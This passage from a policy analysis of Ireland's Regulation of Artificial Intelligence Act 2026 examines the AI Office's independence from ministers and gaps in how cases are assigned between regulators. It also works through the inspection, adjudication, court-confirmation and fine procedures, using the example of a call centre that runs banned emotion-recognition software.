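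Section 11 is stronger because it lets the Minister direct the Office in writing to comply with government policies on AI, and the Office must obey. A direction cannot concern the part of the 2026 Act on adjudication and fines, or three of the Office's functions: coordinating the authorities, helping them to cooperate and investigate jointly, and giving them access to expertise. The Minister must lay each direction before both houses of the Oireachtas, but they have no power to annul it.

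A minister therefore cannot use section 11 to make the Office discourage a joint investigation into a large employer, but could require it to follow a government policy of rapid AI adoption in its publicity and training work. The exemptions cover only functions in section 9, so on a literal reading a direction could also affect the register, the sandboxes and the way the Office sorts complaints. Any direction would still have to specify a government policy, so the section is a poor tool for interfering in a single case.

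The Office is a separate legal body, and its core work is protected from ministerial instructions, so Murphy's claim that it is subordinate to the Department overstates these powers. His claim is more persuasive on appointments and money. The Minister appoints the board, normally from people recommended by the Public Appointments Service, but the 2026 Act let the Minister choose the first board and the first chief executive without a recommendation. The board appoints later chief executives with the Minister's consent. The Minister can also remove a board member on the ground that this is necessary for effective oversight, after giving reasons and considering the member's reply.

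ICCL's request for a dedicated budget fared worst. Under section 37, the Minister "may" advance money to the Office each year with the consent of the minister responsible for public spending, and both ministers must agree to its staff numbers. A minister who disliked the Office's coordination work could not order it to stop but could leave it without the staff to continue. Many Irish public bodies depend on similar annual funding, and there is no evidence that a minister has used funding against the Office.

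The Office has a chief executive rather than a commissioner, a difference of substance as well as title. The chief executive must answer to Oireachtas committees but may not comment on the merits of government policy when giving evidence, a common rule for the heads of Irish public bodies. If a committee asked Byrne whether the Government had been right to choose a distributed model, he would have to decline to answer. Because the Office existed for only five months of 2026, section 40 lets it cover that period and 2027 in one report, due by the end of June 2028, so the Oireachtas may not have an annual report until then.

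### Who settles a dispute between regulators?

The other main criticism is that fifteen authorities will produce fifteen approaches. The Irish Times (2026) headlined its 10 August editorial "Ireland is spreading the burden widely". *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (RPC, 2026), a law firm's briefing from March, advised AI providers and users to expect several regulators and to work out in advance which ones were likely to supervise them.

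The boundaries will sometimes be unclear, as with the bank that monitors its traders for misconduct and uses the results in their appraisals. If a trader thinks the system is unlawful and complains to the Office, the Office makes an initial assessment under section 61 and can send the complaint to a regulator, such as the Workplace Relations Commission. The Office must then tell the trader where it sent the complaint.

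The WRC makes its own assessment. If it thinks the system falls under financial supervision, it can pass the complaint to the Central Bank, which can investigate, take no further action or send it back. Section 61 sets no deadline for these steps and does not make the Office's initial choice of regulator binding. It also does not require the regulators to tell the trader that the complaint has moved again, although their own procedures may require it.

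The opposite problem arises when both regulators investigate. Section 63 allows them to sign a cooperation agreement, which must let them share information and let one stand back while the other acts. The Office, the fundamental rights bodies and the Garda Síochána (the police) can also sign agreements with them. These agreements are voluntary, and a regulator that breaks one keeps all its powers. William Fry expected the rules on complaints and cooperation to determine which authority takes the lead. The rules give the authorities ways to agree on a lead, but do not settle who leads if they disagree.

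Nothing else in the 2026 Act fills the gap. Section 9(4) gives the Office all powers "necessary or expedient" for its functions, but those functions are to coordinate and encourage, and a court would be unlikely to read the phrase as a power to overrule the Central Bank. The Office can bring the two sides together, supply an expert and point out that they are treating similar systems differently. The Minister could also change the boundary for future cases by amending the designations, or the parties could go to court. Section 10 lets the Minister give the Office extra functions connected with its existing ones. Mediation would probably qualify, but a power to bind other regulators might need a new Act.

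The Government argues that using existing expertise is worth the extra coordination. The Department said it chose the distributed model to make use of regulatory experience that Ireland already had, and Smyth said Byrne's team would support a "coordinated and consistent approach". The argument is reasonable for most systems, which fall clearly within one regulator's field. A dispute between the WRC and the Central Bank, for example, is unlikely to affect a medical device company. The argument is weaker for general business software, because a bank, a hospital and a recruitment agency may all use the same product, and disagreements between regulators would affect suppliers of such software most.

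A stronger Office could also conflict with EU law. The AI Act requires competent authorities to use their powers independently, and the GDPR requires the same of the Data Protection Commission. Letting the Office tell them how to decide a case would be hard to reconcile with either law. The Oireachtas could instead let the Office decide only which regulator takes a case, which would raise fewer legal problems and keep the distributed model.

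## How a case is enforced, and what has happened since August 2026

Suppose a call centre uses software that listens to its employees' calls and scores their voices for signs of irritation. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) supervises that ban in Ireland. An employee who objects can complain to the WRC or to the AI Office of Ireland. The complaint will probably start at the Office, because the WRC asks people to use the Office's online form. The Data Protection Commission's *How do I report an issue* also directs people to the Office's website.

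The WRC explains that an AI Act complaint can lead to checks on the system but brings no compensation. To seek compensation, the employee would need to bring an ordinary employment or equality claim, which the WRC also decides. The WRC can dismiss an AI Act complaint as trivial, frivolous or made in bad faith. Section 61 of the 2026 Act also lets it take no further action, but does not specify when that would be justified.

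### Inspections and orders

If the WRC takes up the complaint, its authorised officers investigate. Under powers granted by the Oireachtas, they can enter the call centre, using reasonable force if necessary, copy its records, demand passwords and require people to provide information. They can also obtain the software under a cover identity to test it. They need the occupier's consent or a District Court warrant to enter a home. The High Court settles disputes over legally privileged documents. If an officer compels someone to make a statement, prosecutors generally cannot use it as evidence against that person.

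Access to source code may cause disputes. Section 58 lets a regulator see the code of a high-risk system only under the AI Act's conditions. One condition, according to Matheson's *A deep dive into the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), is that other ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. But section 70 lets officers copy "records", which include algorithms, code and software, without repeating those conditions. The supplier of a high-risk system would probably argue that the stricter rule applies, since EU law takes precedence over section 70.

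Obstructing an officer can lead to a fine of up to €250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Refusing access to source code or ignoring a regulator's order carries at most a €5,000 fine and six months in prison. Directors and managers are personally liable if they consented to an offence or wilfully neglected to prevent it, and this may deter a large company more than a €5,000 fine would.

Without waiting for a fine, officers can issue a contravention notice that requires a company to correct a breach, or to withdraw or recall a product. It covers the main duties for high-risk systems and the transparency rules in Article 50. The company has 14 working days to appeal to the District Court, and the notice has no effect until that period ends or a judge confirms it.

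The call centre would instead receive a prohibition notice, which officers use for banned practices and for products that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The officer needs only a reasonable suspicion and can make the notice effective as soon as the company receives it, so the software could be switched off within days of an inspection. The company has seven working days to appeal but must comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the notice. If it does not comply, the regulator can ask the High Court for an order to stop it.

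### The route to a fine

To seek a fine, the officer sends the company a notice of suspected non-compliance. The notice describes the alleged breach and the evidence, and gives the company a chance to respond. The regulator may publish it straight away, before anyone independent has looked at the case, which could damage a company that has done nothing wrong.

If the officer still believes the company broke the rules, he or she can refer the case to an independent adjudicator, provided the regulator agrees. The referral goes through the AI Office of Ireland, which must assign the next available person on a numbered register, so neither the Office nor the regulator can pick someone sympathetic. The Office nominates adjudicators and the Minister for Enterprise appoints them. Only the Government can remove one, on limited grounds such as serious misconduct.

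The Office assigns the adjudicators in a case and can make rules for their proceedings, but it does not decide the outcome. Its role in a case is therefore more like that of a court registry, although Institute of Directors Ireland's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a briefing for company directors, describes it as the country's effective "AI regulator".

The adjudicator gives the company at least 30 working days to make written submissions and can direct both sides to produce evidence. There is an oral hearing only if a dispute about the facts cannot be resolved without one. The adjudicator then decides whether the breach more likely than not took place (the "balance of probabilities" standard). If it did, the adjudicator invites both sides to comment on the amount of the fine and then sets it.

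The regulator has 14 working days to adopt the finding. It must adopt a finding that clears the company. It can decline to adopt a finding against the company only if it is not satisfied that a breach took place, and it cannot change the fine.

The company then has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court. The court can annul the decision for a serious error of law or fact, for smaller errors that add up to a serious one, or for unfair procedures. A further appeal needs the High Court's permission, which it can give only on a point of law of exceptional public importance.

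If the company does not appeal, the regulator must ask the High Court to confirm the decision. The judge accepts the adjudicator's findings of fact and must confirm the decision unless it rests on an obvious and fundamental legal error or the fine is manifestly excessive. In the second case, the judge can reduce the fine. The company owes nothing until the court confirms the decision, and the fine then goes to the Exchequer, not the regulator.

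### Which authorities use it

Section 78 lists eleven authorities for this procedure:

- Coimisiún na Meán
- the Commission for Railway Regulation
- the Commission for Communications Regulation
- the Commission for Regulation of Utilities
- the Data Protection Commission (DPC)
- the Health and Safety Authority
- the Health Products Regulatory Authority
- the Health Service Executive
- the Marine Survey Office
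- the National Transport Authority
- the WRC

The Central Bank is not among them because it keeps its own system of investigations and sanctions. The 2026 Act adds the AI Act's fines to that system.

The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC) decides its own cases. One of its officers investigates and writes a report, which cannot recommend a fine. At least three CCPC members then decide the case, excluding any member who ordered the investigation. If the company does not appeal, the Circuit Court confirms the decision, whereas the other regulators would have to go to the High Court.

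The CCPC's list of breaches also leaves out the prohibited practices in Article 5. If a talking toy used banned techniques to manipulate children, the CCPC could order it off the market but could not fine its maker for the manipulation.

Neither of the two ministers among the fifteen authorities has a procedure for imposing fines.

### Safeguards and delay

The court stage probably exists for constitutional reasons. The Irish Constitution reserves the administration of justice for judges, apart from limited functions, and a power to fine a company tens of millions of euro is hard to describe as limited. The DPC's fines under the GDPR also need a court's confirmation. Using an outside adjudicator also addresses the reasonable objection that a body that has spent months building a case against a company is badly placed to judge it.

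These protections take time. Even if the company never goes to court, the minimum period for submissions and the period for an appeal total 58 working days, or nearly twelve weeks. The investigation, the company's first response, the adjudicator's work and the wait for a court date add to that. A contested case could take years. For example, if the adjudicator refers a question of law to the High Court, the adjudicator cannot make a finding until the court has answered it. A company with good lawyers has a strong incentive to use each stage, because it pays no fine until the end.

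However, the delay mostly holds up punishment, because a prohibition notice can stop the call centre's software at once, whatever happens to the fine. Delay does more harm where a breach is already over, since a fine may then be the only useful sanction left.

Cost could discourage regulators from referring cases as much as delay could. Under section 119, the regulator pays the adjudicator a fixed daily fee for every working day from assignment to finding, including the weeks spent waiting for the company's submissions. According to Matheson, the Minister confirmed to the Seanad that regulators will have to pay this from their existing budgets. They keep none of the fines. A small body such as the Commission for Railway Regulation might hesitate to refer a difficult case. Each adjudicator can take only one case at a time, so the number of adjudicators appointed limits how many cases can run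 at once.

### How large a fine can be

The maximum depends on the type of breach. Matheson gives these figures, which come from Article 99 of the AI Act:

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million | 7% |
| Most other duties, including transparency | €15 million | 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million | 1% |

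For most companies the ceiling is whichever figure is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, it is whichever is lower.

The emotion software is a prohibited practice, so the top row applies. If the call centre's owner has a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is 7% of that, or €140 million, because this is more than €35 million. A small firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most 7%, or €700,000, because the lower figure applies to small firms. A company with a turnover of €300 million is too big to count as small or medium-sized, and 7% of its turnover is only €21 million, so its maximum is €35 million, or almost 12% of turnover.

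If a public body ran the call centre, the maximum fine would be €1 million, whatever its budget. The AI Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its public bodies. One argument for a low maximum is that such a fine only moves public money back to the Exchequer. An order to stop or a published finding would probably have more effect on a government agency than a fine.

These are all maximum fines. The adjudicator must set a fine that is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, considering factors such as how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

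### What regulators can enforce now

Because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, regulators can currently enforce little beyond the bans and the transparency duties. The Institute of Directors Ireland notes that authorities could start enforcing the existing bans and most transparency duties, including those for chatbots and deepfakes, on 2 August 2026. Since 2 December, providers have also had to mark AI-generated content so that it can be detected. Until December 2027, contravention notices will be useful mainly for transparency breaches.

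The European AI Office's new powers under the Omnibus could split the call centre case between two regulators. If the seller of the emotion software also developed the AI model inside it, that office would deal with the seller and the WRC with the call centre, provided the two businesses were unrelated. In cross-border cases, Section 76 lets Irish officers enter premises with a warrant to help the Commission or another country's authority in a joint investigation, which could be useful when a company's European headquarters are in Dublin.

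A more serious problem is that most of the authorities responsible for the bans may be unable to fine anyone. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought the 2026 Act into operation on 31 July, except for the two entries in section 78 that name Coimisiún na Meán and the DPC. Both can carry out inspections and issue notices, but without those entries they cannot send a case to an adjudicator. The Department gave no reason in its summary of the Order. Both bodies already have procedures for fining companies under other laws, so the Government may intend to adapt those instead.

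It is less clear what powers the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) has. Its entry in section 78 did come into operation, and the WRC confirms that the amended designation rules name it as a market surveillance authority. Under the wording of the 2026 Act, it should already have the powers described above. Yet the WRC tells the public that additional legislation "in the coming months" will provide its supervision and enforcement powers, and does not explain what is missing. If the WRC is right, the complaint about the call centre cannot yet lead to an inspection or a fine.

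The Central Bank, the fourth authority responsible for prohibited practices, can fine for them only in financial services. Unless later legislation has changed this, it is the only Irish authority with a clear power to fine anyone for a prohibited practice. The other eight bodies in the section 78 procedure mostly supervise high-risk systems and have few rules to enforce before December 2027, so Ireland's working procedure for fines mainly covers rules that do not apply yet.

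### Preparations since August

The further legislation that the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment promised for autumn 2026 may have to cover more than the changes made by the Digital Omnibus. The WRC's statement suggests that the new law will also have to cover its powers, and it may have to do so for the DPC and Coimisiún na Meán as well.

Before any case can start, the Minister must set the adjudicators' qualifications, contract terms and daily fee, and then appoint the people the Office nominates. When the Department announced the Office's establishment, it did not mention any adjudicators or give the Office's staff numbers or budget. A confirmed fine in 2026 was never realistic under this procedure, because the fixed periods for submissions and appeal would have taken up 58 of the about 88 working days between 31 July and early December.

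Under the 2026 Act, the Office "may" set up a regulatory sandbox where companies can test new systems, but the AI Act requires every state to have at least one, originally by August 2026. A company can also ask the relevant regulator for permission to test a high-risk system in real conditions outside a sandbox. If the regulator refuses, the company can have an independent person review the decision, but the reviewer can only recommend that the regulator reconsider it.

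Much of the detailed guidance has come from the European Commission. It published its final guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July, and about 190 organisations had signed its code of practice on AI-generated content before the August deadline, according to the Institute of Directors. The WRC has given employers some practical advice, such as to list the AI tools they use in recruitment and staff management and check whether any might be prohibited. It says more guidance will follow as the Irish system develops.

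Outsiders may find it hard to tell when the first investigations begin, because regulators can choose whether to publish a notice of suspected non-compliance. Once a regulator using the section 78 procedure adopts a finding against a company, the company commits an offence if it reveals the decision without permission before the regulator publishes it. The Oireachtas also excluded most of the Office's records from the Freedom of Information Act, but not those on general administration. A journalist could therefore ask how much the Office spends on its premises, but probably not how many complaints it has forwarded about a particular company.
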